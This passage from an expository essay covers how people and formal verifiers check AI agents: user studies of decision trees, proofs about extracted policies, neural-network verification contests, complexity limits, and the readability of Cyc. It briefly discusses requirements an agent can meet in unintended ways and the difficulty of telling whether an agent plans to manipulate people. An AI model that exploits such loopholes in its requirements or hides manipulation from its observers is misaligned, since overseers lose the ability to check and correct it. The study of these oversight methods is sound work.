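The driving experiment is a small test of the size measure. The written version of the tree repeats the conditions leading to each leaf, so a balanced tree with four leaves has three conditions as a diagram and eight as text. If size predicted difficulty well, participants should have found the text harder, but Paleja and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy, time or ratings. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

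The measurements also don't account for what labels mean to a reader. If the household robot's rules used "x2" instead of "shut", they would run just as fast and take up slightly less space, but people would find them harder to follow. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that a large tree with clear terms may be easier to read than a small one without them, and call for user studies to find out which measurements track human understanding.

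### Noticing mistakes and knowing when to trust

An observer who can work out an agent's next action may still miss a fault in the agent. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can find faults in formal requirements for an agent playing capture-the-flag on a grid. They wrote the requirements in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, such as "reach the flag within 20 steps and never touch an opponent". The 62 participants, some of whom already knew formal methods, judged whether each set of requirements would keep the agent safe and let it complete its task.

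Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their accuracy depended on their education and their familiarity with formal methods. They also tended to approve whatever they read, which made them more accurate on valid requirements and less accurate on faulty ones, which an inspector most needs to catch.

A clear statement can mislead a reader. The household robot could satisfy "Never push the cup against a shut door" by never moving at all, even though the requirement sounds sensible. A reader who understands every word can still miss this fault, because finding it requires thinking of behavior that the statement allows but its author didn't want.

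Siu and colleagues' result is evidence against assuming that people can check a statement because they can read it. It doesn't show that explicit statements are worse than opaque policies, because no one in the study was asked to find faults in a neural network, which would probably be even harder without special tools. Researchers have found faults by reading trees, such as the Pong player's reliance on following its opponent's paddle and the grid agent's failure to learn to look for its goal. But they were experts examining their own systems, and such reports don't show how many faults readers miss.

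Readable knowledge can also increase people's trust without giving them good grounds for it. In the Minecraft experiment, participants believed they were playing with three different agents, but all three ran the same program. They rated the agent as more intelligent and a better teammate when they could see its trees than when they had no explanation. When the display contained only the tree that chose the agent's actions, they also trusted the agent more. Since the program was the same, these differences reflect the display. This is a reason for caution about the trust ratings in the *CausalXRL* study, where participants' confidence that the agents would act as the local graphs indicated averaged 4.38 out of 5.

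The experiments support explicit agents most clearly on prediction. People work out the actions of a small tree faster than those of a small network, and the driving study suggests they do it more accurately. Watching a small tree in use also helps them anticipate an agent. These results come from testing a few dozen people on trees with only a handful of leaves, so they are weak evidence about a policy with 1,024 leaves. The evidence on finding mistakes is less encouraging, and people's trust in an agent is a poor guide to how well they understand it.

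A single experiment could measure all three. Researchers could delete rule 2 from the household robot, train a small network to make the same mistake, and give each agent's description to a different group. Participants would say what the robot will do at the shut cabinet, whether it will complete its task, and how sure they are. Someone who answers "put the cup in the cabinet" has predicted the action correctly but may not have noticed that the door is still shut.

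## Proving that an agent will never take a given action

Predicting an agent's actions correctly in a few situations doesn't show what it will do in all the others, and neither does testing. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) examined a decision tree that balances a pole on a moving cart and found that it failed from 12 of 100 million randomly chosen starting states. An observer who watched 1,000 runs would have about one chance in 8,300 of seeing a failure.

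Verification replaces test runs with a proof. It needs a precise requirement and a mathematical model of the agent, which for a tree or a neural network can be the policy itself. If the requirement concerns what happens in the world, verification also needs a model of the surroundings that predicts the result of each action. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the requirement holds in every case. If it doesn't hold, the verifier may find a counterexample, a situation where the agent violates the requirement. The verifier can also run out of time or memory before it reaches an answer.

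*Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) describes learned factory-scheduling programs that people can "verify" and edit. This is a looser use of the word, because a person who reads a program and finds it sensible has not proved anything about it.

### One requirement and two controllers

Take the requirement "never push right when the cart is past the limit". Let x be the cart's position, with the limit at x = 2, and let θ be the pole's lean, which is positive when the pole leans right. One possible controller is a decision tree with four leaves:

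| Leaf | Conditions | Push |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x ≤ 1.5 and θ ≤ 0 | left |
| 2 | x ≤ 1.5 and θ > 0 | right |
| 3 | x > 1.5 and θ ≤ 0.1 | left |
| 4 | x > 1.5 and θ > 0.1 | right |

Checking four paths covers all of the infinitely many positions and angles. Leaves 1 and 3 never push right. Leaf 2 does, but only when x is at most 1.5, so the cart can't be past the limit. Leaf 4 breaks the requirement, for example when x is 2.1 and θ is 0.2. If someone changes leaf 4's action to "left", checking the four paths again proves that the requirement holds.

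The other controller is a small neural network. It pushes right if the score is above 0, and left otherwise.

```
p = max(0, x − 1)
q = max(0, θ)
score = q − 0.5p
```

Here p and q are ReLU units, which are "off" when they output zero and "on" otherwise. Once an observer fixes which units are on, the network is a weighted sum and is easy to check. Two units have four on-off patterns, but p must be on past the limit, which leaves two. If q is off, the score is −0.5(x − 1), which is below −0.5. If q is on, the score is θ − 0.5(x − 1), which is below 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, assuming the pole's lean θ is never more than 0.3. The score is therefore never positive past the limit, so the network meets the requirement.

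A network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, but a verifier can rule out many at once by calculating bounds. Past the limit, p is above 1 and q is at most 0.3, so the score is below −0.2 for all four patterns. In larger networks the bounds are often too loose to settle the question, because they allow for combinations of values that can't occur together. The verifier then splits the problem, for instance into one case with a certain unit on and another with it off, and calculates tighter bounds for each. This method, called branch and bound, is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the contest described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

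### Following a tree through time

"The cart never goes past the limit" is a harder requirement, because a cart that is already moving right can roll past the limit while the controller pushes left. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) points out that a policy can resist small disturbances at every step and still become unsafe as errors build up over a long run.

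König and colleagues verify trees over many steps by tracking whole sets of states:

1. Start with a box that contains every allowed starting state.
2. Cut the box wherever one of the tree's thresholds runs through it, so that the tree chooses a single action for each piece.
3. Use a model of the cart and pole to calculate where each piece could end up, and enclose the result in a new box.
4. Check whether any box reaches an unsafe state. If none does, repeat from step 2.

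The new boxes are usually slightly too large, so they can include states the cart would never reach. The check may therefore raise a false alarm, but a verdict of "safe" is still a proof.

### VIPER and proofs about extracted trees

The idea of extracting a tree from a trained network in order to prove things about it goes back to VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. VIPER works like this:

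1. The network plays, and VIPER records each state along with the network's action.
2. VIPER fits a tree to these records.
3. The tree plays, and VIPER records the states it gets into, along with what the network would have done there.
4. VIPER adds these to the records, fits a new tree, and repeats. At the end it keeps the best tree.

VIPER fits a tree using more examples from states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. Ordinary fidelity scores don't reflect these differences between states. VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score in Atari Pong, while an earlier method without this weighting needed 7,967.

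Bastani and colleagues then used a verifier to check whether a tree could ever lose a simplified version of Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent. They only needed to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies after each return. The tree had 31 nodes and had played perfectly in tests, but the verifier found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen, and the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. When they either added a rule at the top of the tree or made the paddle slightly longer, the verifier proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

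The original network did not fail in that situation, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it failed in others. A proof about an extracted tree applies to the network only if both choose the same action in every relevant situation. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) extracted trees from networks that control teams of agents, verified the trees, and then tested the networks on random samples. The networks' safety results differed from the trees' by less than 0.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that the networks behave like the trees, but such tests can miss rare failures. Developers can avoid the problem by using the tree in place of the network.

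Another experiment measured how much a situation in Atari Pong could change before the policy changed its action. The check took under three seconds per situation for the 769-node tree. For a neural network with the same inputs, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds in four situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Verifiers for networks have improved since then, so the gap may be smaller.

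VIPER's proof for the cart and pole was much weaker than the one for simplified Pong because it covered only the first ten steps and used a simplified model of the motion. König and colleagues later examined six tree-based policies with nearly perfect scores, three of them made with VIPER. They verified all six for ten steps but could not verify any for 200. Two of the VIPER trees did fail before step 200, including the one that fails from 12 in 100 million starting states.

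### Proving what an agent chooses given its beliefs

Verification can also start from an agent's beliefs. A belief-desire-intention agent stores its beliefs, goals and plans as separate statements and chooses a plan based on its current beliefs and goals. In a robot or spacecraft, such an agent may make the high-level decisions while an ordinary control system handles the movements.

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) verifies these agents by model checking, which explores every possible execution of a system. Its tools can check the actual program as well as a simplified model. Checking the program is slower, but it verifies the code that will make the decisions.

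Dennis and colleagues list the perceptions that the program can respond to and try every combination, without modeling the world. For the household robot, the relevant perceptions are whether it is at the cabinet and whether the door is shut, which gives four combinations. The robot chooses "put" in only one of them, when it believes it is at the cabinet and the door is open. It therefore never chooses "put" while it believes the door is shut.

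In logical notation, the requirement changes from □¬bad to □B¬bad, where □ means "always", ¬ means "not" and B means "the agent believes". Dennis and colleagues say the second formula means that the agent never believes something bad happens. The formula is stronger than that explanation, because it requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad happens. An agent with no belief either way about the door would satisfy the explanation but not the formula, so an observer needs to know which one the verifier proved.

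Dennis and colleagues argue that when an agent replaces a human operator, the check should be whether it would make the same choices as the operator, given the same information. They note that the guarantee covers the agent's decisions, not their effects. To draw conclusions about the world, an observer can add explicit assumptions about it afterward. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) extends the approach to probabilities by translating agent programs for PRISM, a model checker that handles chance events. It also proposes that an agent run such checks itself before choosing an action.

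This kind of proof requires an observer to specify the agent's beliefs in a form that a verifier can use. For example, the observer can use a verifier to check whether a neural network ever chooses "put" when the input *shut* is 1. But if the network works from camera images, no variable represents its belief about the door. The observer could use a probe to supply one, but the proof would then depend on the probe's accuracy.

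### What verifiers can handle in 2025 and 2026

The networks in the latest verification contest range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. These are sizes that verifiers attempt, and a place on the list doesn't mean that any of them succeeded. The largest networks also come with narrow requirements, as these examples show:

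| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 | The controller is stable within a given region |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Safety conditions hold for all states within bounds |
| Collision advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Ten rules about which turn to advise |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | Output stays close to a simpler formula |
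| Classifying photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | Changing certain pixels in one photograph doesn't change the answer |

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, so it has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. When researchers first verified these networks, the checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The neural network verification contest now allows 116 seconds per check.

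The proposer of one contest task tested α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, on six image classifiers, with 10,000 checks each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per check. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks, or 5%, though the share was 14% for one classifier. The classifiers' developers had trained them specifically to make such proofs possible, so ordinary networks of the same size would probably be harder to verify.

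The contest's language task uses classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. A much larger language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only what the small classifier does with those numbers. An agent that uses a language model to choose its actions has billions of parameters, many times more than VGG-16.

For trees, the difficulty is mostly the number of steps. König and colleagues retrained trees that had failed verification, starting half of the practice runs from states that led to the verifier's counterexamples. For the cart and pole, this raised the average number of steps they could prove safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. None of the 48 runs reached the goal of 200 steps, and 40 ended because the verifier ran out of memory. The thresholds keep cutting the boxes into more pieces, so even a small tree can produce too many to store.

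They had more success with a car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 53 of 60 runs, they produced a tree that provably gets the car to the top within 200 steps from every allowed starting position. Retraining without the counterexamples achieved this in 46 runs. Much of the success therefore came from more training and repeated checking.

The sizes of the trees and networks in these results can't be compared directly, because most of the contest's tasks concern a single output of a network, whereas König and colleagues followed their trees through hundreds of decisions.

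Verifiers can also be wrong. The contest gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, and some of its tasks have known answers or hidden counterexamples meant to expose faulty tools. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round when they run a network, so the running program can differ from the proof when a result is very close to the limit set by a requirement.

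### How hard the questions are in principle

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared three types of model that turn yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer:

- A decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that its branches can rejoin. No path tests the same input twice.
- A perceptron adds up its weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold.
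- A multilayer network has layers of ReLU units between its inputs and its answer.

They worked out how the worst-case time needed to answer four questions grows with the size of the model. "Polynomial" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, which computer scientists usually treat as manageable. The other labels mark problems that are NP-hard, which means no method can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most experts doubt.

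| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these particular inputs settle the answer? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Can changing at most k inputs change the answer? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do any k or fewer inputs settle the answer? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the rest give "yes"? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

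The question about particular inputs is closest to the cart requirement. An observer fixes "past the limit" as true and asks whether the answer is always "don't push right", whatever the other inputs are. To check this in a decision diagram, a program only has to follow the branches that agree with the fixed input. For a multilayer network, the question is coNP-complete, which here means that a counterexample is easy to confirm once someone finds it, but showing that none exists can be very hard.

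Proving that a ReLU network never produces a given output is hard because ReLU units can compute logical operations. If a and b are each 0 or 1, max(0, 1 − a) computes "not a", and max(0, a + b − 1) computes "a and b". Units like these can be combined into a network that outputs 1 exactly when a long logical formula is true. Proving that this network never outputs 1 means proving that no assignment of true and false to its variables makes the formula true, which is a standard hard problem. The verification contest includes 100 networks built from formulas in this way.

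One measure of how close an agent is to a different decision is the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to produce it. A program can compute this number for a decision diagram by working backward from the answers and tracking the fewest changes needed at each point. The problem is NP-complete for a multilayer network.

An observer could explain a decision briefly by finding a short list of inputs whose values determine the answer. Finding such a list is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees. It is easy for a perceptron, because a program can rank the inputs by how much they support the answer. For a multilayer network, computer scientists believe the problem would remain hard even with a machine that solved any NP problem in one step.

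Counting the settings of the remaining inputs that lead to a given answer shows how often the agent would give that answer if those inputs were random. A program can count them quickly for a decision diagram by adding up the counts from each branch. Exact counting is equally hard for perceptrons and multilayer networks, but Barceló and colleagues show that good approximations are feasible for perceptrons and, under standard assumptions, not for multilayer networks.

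Decision diagrams are therefore easier to check than multilayer networks on all four questions, but this advantage is relative to the size of the model. Suppose an agent must answer "yes" when an odd number of its 20 inputs are 1. A decision tree needs 2²⁰ leaves, about a million, because every path has to test all 20 inputs, while a network can do it with 20 ReLU units. So a check that is fast for the size of the tree could still take longer than checking the network.

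These results also describe worst cases, so they don't rule out quick proofs for many real networks. They also don't show that the worst cases take exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis proposed that the worst cases of 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete logic problem, do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported that an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as exp(n/√log n). This grows more slowly than an exponential but faster than any polynomial.

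Some explicit agents are also hard to verify, because finding exact probabilities in a Bayesian network is NP-hard. The graph of rain and sprinklers needed a table of only four rows, but a graph with 30 yes-or-no variables could need more than a billion. Programs can often take shortcuts when most variables have few connections, but no known shortcut works for every graph. A requirement such as "never drive on when the probability of a collision is above 1%" could therefore be hard to check even if every entry in the graph is clear.

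First-order logic, which can express statements about "every" or "some" object, is harder still. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can always determine whether a conclusion follows from a set of such statements. If the conclusion does follow, a program can eventually find a proof, but if it doesn't, the search may never end. "Never" requirements are a particular problem because, for an agent that acts whenever its knowledge base implies that it should, proving that it will never push right means proving that a conclusion does not follow. The household robot avoids this problem because its rules refer to only a few facts, each either true or false.

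### What a proof leaves open

A proof doesn't show that the requirement is the right one. The repaired cart tree never pushes right once the cart passes 1.5, but it can push right until then, and a cart moving fast enough by that point would still roll past 2. Siu and colleagues asked participants to judge formal requirements and found that they often missed such gaps. A time limit can also leave a gap. When König and colleagues retrained their cart-pole trees to be safe for 200 steps, the average score over 500 steps fell from 496 to 423, probably because many practice runs stopped at step 200.

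If the proof uses a model of the agent's surroundings, that model may be false. Simplified Pong, for example, has no friction, and the ball's vertical speed never falls below a set minimum. Bastani and colleagues could not try to prove that their tree always wins at Atari Pong, because they had no model of how the game works. König and colleagues had exact equations for the cart and pole, but a real cart with a worn wheel would not follow them. Dennis and colleagues state their assumptions separately, partly because users may have trouble finding assumptions inside a detailed model of the world.

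Finally, perception may report the wrong state. If a camera system reports the cart's position as 1.4 when it is 2.1, the repaired tree may push right even though the proof about the tree is correct.

A network that works directly from images has no separate input for the cart's position, and nobody can list every image that shows a cart past the limit. The taxiing-aircraft task in the verification contest avoids this problem with a second network that generates camera images. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that vary the surroundings, and passes the resulting image to the controller. The verifier treats the two networks as one, so a proof covers every image the generator can produce within the chosen input ranges. Whether the proof also holds on a real taxiway depends on how closely those images match what the aircraft's camera sees.

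## Whether explicit knowledge stays readable as it grows

The explicit agents in these experiments and proofs have very little knowledge. The household robot has one fact and three rules, and a perfect version of ADAM's causal graph would have 32 links. An agent with as much knowledge of the world as a person would need far more facts and rules, and Muehlhauser warned that a logical system might stop being clear by the time it had 100,000 rules.

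Some critics argue that any agent with as much knowledge as a large neural network would be unreadable, whatever form the knowledge took. If they are right, these networks are hard to read mainly because of how much knowledge they contain, and storing it as rules or graphs would not make it much easier to read.

### The argument from the world's complexity

In the discussion of *Glass box learners want to be black box* (Wyeth, 2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made the argument by asking whether, if an agent knows that tires are usually black, someone wrote that fact into its source code.

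If a programmer writes into an agent's source code that tires are black, the code also needs exceptions, because some tires are other colors and black ones stop looking black when they get muddy. It needs similar entries for everything else the agent knows, which would make it far too long and complicated for anyone to understand. If nobody writes the fact in, the source code must define an algorithm that learns it. That algorithm could be short and clear, but the knowledge it produces may not be. GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion learned numbers, or parameters, also came from a short, clear algorithm.

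Changing the form of the learned knowledge doesn't obviously make it easier to read. A causal graph with 175 billion arrows between unlabeled nodes would consist of entries such as "node 31,002,417 affects node 8,640,155 with strength 0.03". A much smaller store probably couldn't hold enough knowledge. An adult knows about 20,000 words, so a store with 175,000 parameters would have fewer than nine parameters per word.

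The theorem by Richens and colleagues supports part of this argument, since it shows that agents need more accurate world models as they become more capable. But an accurate model of a simple world can be small, so the argument also needs the premise that the world is complicated. The tire example illustrates that premise well enough.

Byrnes had earlier compared the two kinds of system by counting unlabeled parameters, in a comment on *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. Byrnes finds it plausible that a probabilistic program (a model written as code that includes chance events) often needs far fewer of these parameters than a neural network to solve the same problem. A program with 5 is easier to interpret than a network with 5,000. But people can't interpret either a program with a trillion or a network with a quadrillion, even though the program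 is again 1,000 times smaller.

The smaller number therefore matters only when someone could read that many parameters. At one parameter per second, a person could read 5,000 in under an hour and a half, but a trillion would take more than 31,000 years. M also isn't always the smaller number. For some tasks, such as checking whether an odd number of inputs are 1, a small network can replace an enormous decision tree.

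Byrnes's comparison leaves out knowledge stores in which people have named every node and written every entry. The problem in the first half of the tire argument applies to those stores instead, and only a project that tried to write down common sense could show how serious it is.

### Whether some other design would be easier to read

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (1a3orn, 2023), an essay by a pseudonymous writer, argues that people who hope for a more readable alternative to neural networks are probably hoping for something that doesn't exist. The matrices of the title are the grids of numbers that hold a network's weights. The argument has three parts:

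- General intelligence probably requires a huge number of simple, similar units connected to each other. Animal brains work this way, and neural networks quickly overtook hand-built systems for translation, speech and vision that had taken researchers many years. 1a3orn says this is not proof.
- Among systems of that type, matrices are the easiest to study. Brain cells fire at irregular times, which makes their activity harder to follow than a network's orderly steps. In a brain or a similar physical device, even measuring the strength of one connection could be a major task, whereas anyone with a copy of a network can read all its weights.
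- The difficulty comes from what the network learns about. A network trained on images builds detectors for lines, then curves, then faces. Text covers everything people can discuss, so any model that predicted text as well as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would be hard to understand at first.

The second claim compares matrices only with brains and brain-like devices, the only other routes to general intelligence that anyone knows will work, so it can't rule out a more readable design that nobody has built. Nobody has tested the third claim, since no system of a very different kind has predicted text that well.

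1a3orn also points to successes in understanding networks, such as an edit that made a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. That evidence is weaker than it looked in 2023, because Gu and colleagues later found that an edited model may give the new answer to one form of a question and the old answer to another.

Cole Wyeth, who works on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, considers a different hope, that researchers could write a short, elegant program for intelligence and understand it completely. Wyeth thinks such a program may exist, but expects it to become complicated as it learns and eventually to look like noise. Fairly simple training code, for example, produces a complicated language model. If the short program also became complicated, the fact that researchers understood it at the start might not make it any safer.

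Wyeth also gives a reason based on compression. If a file contains a pattern, a program can use it to shorten the file. A file that is already as short as possible has no such patterns left, so it looks random to anyone who doesn't know how to unpack it. If a learner stored its knowledge as efficiently as possible, the stored knowledge would look random in the same way.

Wyeth describes the essay as intuitive speculation with some mathematical support. ADAM is a small exception to the pattern. Its graph stays readable as ADAM learns, but it covers only links between items, and the rest of what ADAM knows is in a language model.

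### What Legg's theorem proves

Wyeth also cites a theorem from Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), which is about programs that predict endless sequences of 0s and 1s. A predictor reads the symbols so far and guesses the next one. It "can learn" a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes. The complexity of a sequence, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and a predictor's complexity is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

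The theorem says that if a predictor p can learn every sequence with a complexity of n or less, then

```
K(p) > n − c
```

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n. In other words, a predictor that can learn everything up to some level of complexity must be about that complex itself.

The proof builds a sequence that defeats the predictor:

1. Ask p for its first guess and write down the opposite symbol.
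2. Show p that symbol, ask for its next guess, and again write the opposite. Repeat forever.
3. The predictor is wrong every time, so it can't learn this sequence. Since p can learn every sequence with a complexity up to n, this one must have a complexity above n.
4. But a program can generate the sequence using only p and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p. Therefore p's complexity can't be much below n.

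This result is about length, and a long program can still be easy to understand. For example, Legg's proof that such predictors exist describes one only slightly longer than n bits. It runs every program of length n or less in parallel and copies one whose output matches the sequence so far. It also stores the number of these programs that produce endless output, which determines when it stops waiting for slow programs. That number makes up almost all of the predictor's length. A person can understand the procedure in a few minutes, but nobody could easily check that the number is right.

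The theorem also covers only predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to a given complexity, whereas an agent only has to cope with the world it is in. Even a program that always guesses 0 can learn some extremely complex sequences, such as a million random symbols followed by endless 0s.

Legg also shows that the sequences that require long predictors take extremely long to compute. If a program can write a sequence's first n symbols in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for every large enough n, then one short, fixed predictor can learn the sequence. That predictor is useless in practice, because it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, which could mean about 10⁶⁰ steps by the hundredth symbol. Legg notes that versions of the theorem hold for complexity measures that account for computing time, so a predictor that has to be both powerful and fast may still need to be long.

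Finally, the bound applies to the predictor before it sees the sequence, so it doesn't show that a short learning program must grow into a complicated one. Wyeth deals with this by treating the trained language model as the predictor, since it goes on learning from the text in its prompt. That is a reasonable way to apply the theorem, but the theorem still doesn't show whether people could read the model. The simpler point about tires better supports the claim that a knowledgeable agent will be hard to read.

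### Restricting how people build the agent

Connor Leahy, an AI safety researcher and campaigner, replied to Byrnes in 2025 that engineers usually make complex things secure by restricting how they build them, rather than by building them any way that works and trying to secure them afterward. Programmers who write software in a suitable language and follow suitable patterns can often prove that it is secure without much trouble. Proving even simple things about an unknown program downloaded from the internet is much harder. Leahy hopes for similar restrictions on how an AI system learns, so that people could prove the resulting system safe.

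Byrnes accepts part of the comparison. Someone who writes a program can easily leave out a backdoor, but may find it very hard to show that a stranger's program has none. The verification contest provides a small example for neural networks, since some developers trained image classifiers specifically to make proofs about them possible. Leahy explained why it would be valuable to have a method that did this for an agent with a person's knowledge of the world, but did not name one.

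A known storage format could also help an observer check a store, even one with a billion entries. If every belief were stored as a link between two concepts, the observer could write software to find all the links into "open the cabinet", list the ones added since yesterday, or trace a conclusion back to its sources, without reading the other entries. The observer would still need to know which node represented "cabinet", so this works best when the nodes have reliable labels.

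Byrnes doubts that the format would help with the distinctions that matter most for safety. For example, knowing that an agent stores its beliefs as a graph doesn't help an observer tell whether the agent is planning to advise a person or manipulate them.

Being able to read an agent's goals isn't enough if its world model is unreadable, because the goals refer to things in the world model. If the household robot's goal is "keep people safe", the observer also has to find out what the robot counts as a person, which is recorded in the world model. A false belief can also make a good goal dangerous. A robot that mistook a sleeping child for a pile of laundry might harm the child without violating its goal as it understood it. Some people would still accept an unreadable world model if they could read the goals, but this requires an agent that keeps the two separate, which language models don't.

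It may be more practical to read only the knowledge that affected a particular decision. MYCIN's history tree allowed this with several hundred rules. Cyc was an attempt to do the same with tens of millions of statements.

### Cyc

Doug Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to write down common sense in a form that a computer could reason from. He expected that once Cyc contained enough knowledge, it would learn the rest by reading and eventually by running experiments. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) estimate that the work took 2,000 person-years over four decades. In that time, people wrote tens of millions of statements by hand in CycL, a logical language that can express statements about beliefs, plans and other statements.

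The staff decided what to write down by looking for things that authors assume their readers know. For example, a reader of "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" knows that the head belongs to the horse, because horses have heads and barns don't. The staff then made each fact as general as they could, so "horses have heads" became "animals have heads".

General rules kept the store much smaller than the tire argument might suggest. For example, Cyc used the standard biological classification and one rule to infer that a moose is not a mouse: if neither of two groups contains the other, assume that nothing belongs to both. Storing a separate rule for each pair of the 10,000 most common types of living things would have taken about 100 million rules.

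This economy makes individual entries harder to interpret. Nearly everything in Cyc is true only by default, and exceptions can have their own exceptions. For example, teachers usually sit for much of the day, gym teachers don't, and a particular gym teacher might. Each statement also belongs to a context, so Jedi exist in the *Star Wars* context but not in the real-world one. An observer who finds a statement in Cyc therefore can't assume that Cyc will apply it to a given case.

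#### What an observer could read

Reading all of Cyc's knowledge base would be difficult but possible. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025), a critical history, puts its size at about 30 million statements. At ten seconds each, one person would need roughly 40 working years to read them, so a team of 40 could finish in about a year. But the team would have read only what people had entered, and according to Lenat and Marcus, Cyc could draw tens of billions of new conclusions in a single step of reasoning.

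For a single answer, Cyc could print every step of its reasoning and the source of every fact and rule it used. Asked whether a person watching their daughter take her first step is smiling, Cyc would derive the answer from the premises that a daughter is a child, that people love their children, that a first step is an achievement, and that people are happy and smile when someone they love achieves something. Templates turned the logic into stiff but readable English.

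Cyc could also show the arguments for and against a conclusion. In an example from Lenat and Marcus, Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, which suggests that Fred does too, but in the example most people in Vitoria speak Basque at home, which suggests that he speaks Basque. Cyc gives the second argument priority because it is more specific. Someone who disagreed could see which statement to dispute.

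Liu recounts an early mistake that shows why this is useful. Cyc inferred that a bronze statue would still be a statue after someone melted it. Its knowledge base included the fact that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but not that a statue has to keep its shape. The developers could identify the missing fact, which would be much harder with a neural network that made the same mistake.

The program that used the knowledge was harder to inspect. A general theorem prover, which can work with any statement in the language, was far too slow, so the developers added more than 1,100 specialized reasoners. Many kept their own copies of the knowledge in forms they could process faster. One stored in advance, for each place, all the places that contain it, so it could confirm in one step that Austin is in the Milky Way. An observer who reads the CycL statements is therefore not always reading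 the version of the knowledge that produced the answer.

Cyc kept its general theorem prover as a last resort until Lenat noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. In a footnote, Lenat recalls that "we quietly turned the general theorem prover off" about a decade earlier, which made Cyc slightly faster and otherwise changed nothing. But it also means that when Cyc failed to reach a conclusion, an observer could not infer that the conclusion didn't follow from its knowledge. Checking that a belief was absent, already difficult with small knowledge stores, would have been close to impossible.

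Few outsiders could check any of this because Cycorp, Lenat's company, never released the full system. It released part of the knowledge base as OpenCyc in 2001 and withdrew it in 2017. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which is sympathetic to Lenat's aims, suggests that this secrecy may be why Cyc had so little influence on other researchers.

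#### What Cyc achieved

Some of Cyc's commercial work depended on its explanations. One project with the Cleveland Clinic looked for patients who could take part in medical studies. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), doctors would type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and Cyc was supposed to explain why it chose each patient.

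In another project with the clinic, Cyc looked for explanations of statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases. For one mutation, it produced a chain of about ten steps ending in early osteoporosis. The chain also predicted that the patient would have slightly raised levels of active vitamin D, which researchers could check in the patient database. Readable explanations are especially useful when they make testable predictions like this one. Lenat and Marcus don't report how many of Cyc's explanations passed such tests.

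Overall, Liu judges that Cyc failed. It cost about $200 million and never began to learn by itself, despite Lenat's repeated predictions that it soon would. It also never took part in public benchmarks. Its known commercial uses resembled services that ordinary database and software companies sell, with no evidence that its common sense gave it an advantage.

Cyc's defenders point to different qualities. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, quotes a researcher who had used Cyc's representations for decades and considered Cyc the most expressive knowledge base in existence. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls it a magnificent experiment but thinks it showed that AI needs more than logic. Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc was often too slow and its knowledge often not broad or deep enough. They propose combining it with language models,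 which could draft new statements while Cyc checked the models' claims. When they asked GPT-3 to translate a question about someone touching a blue object, it wrote a version in which the date touched the object, though later models would probably do better.

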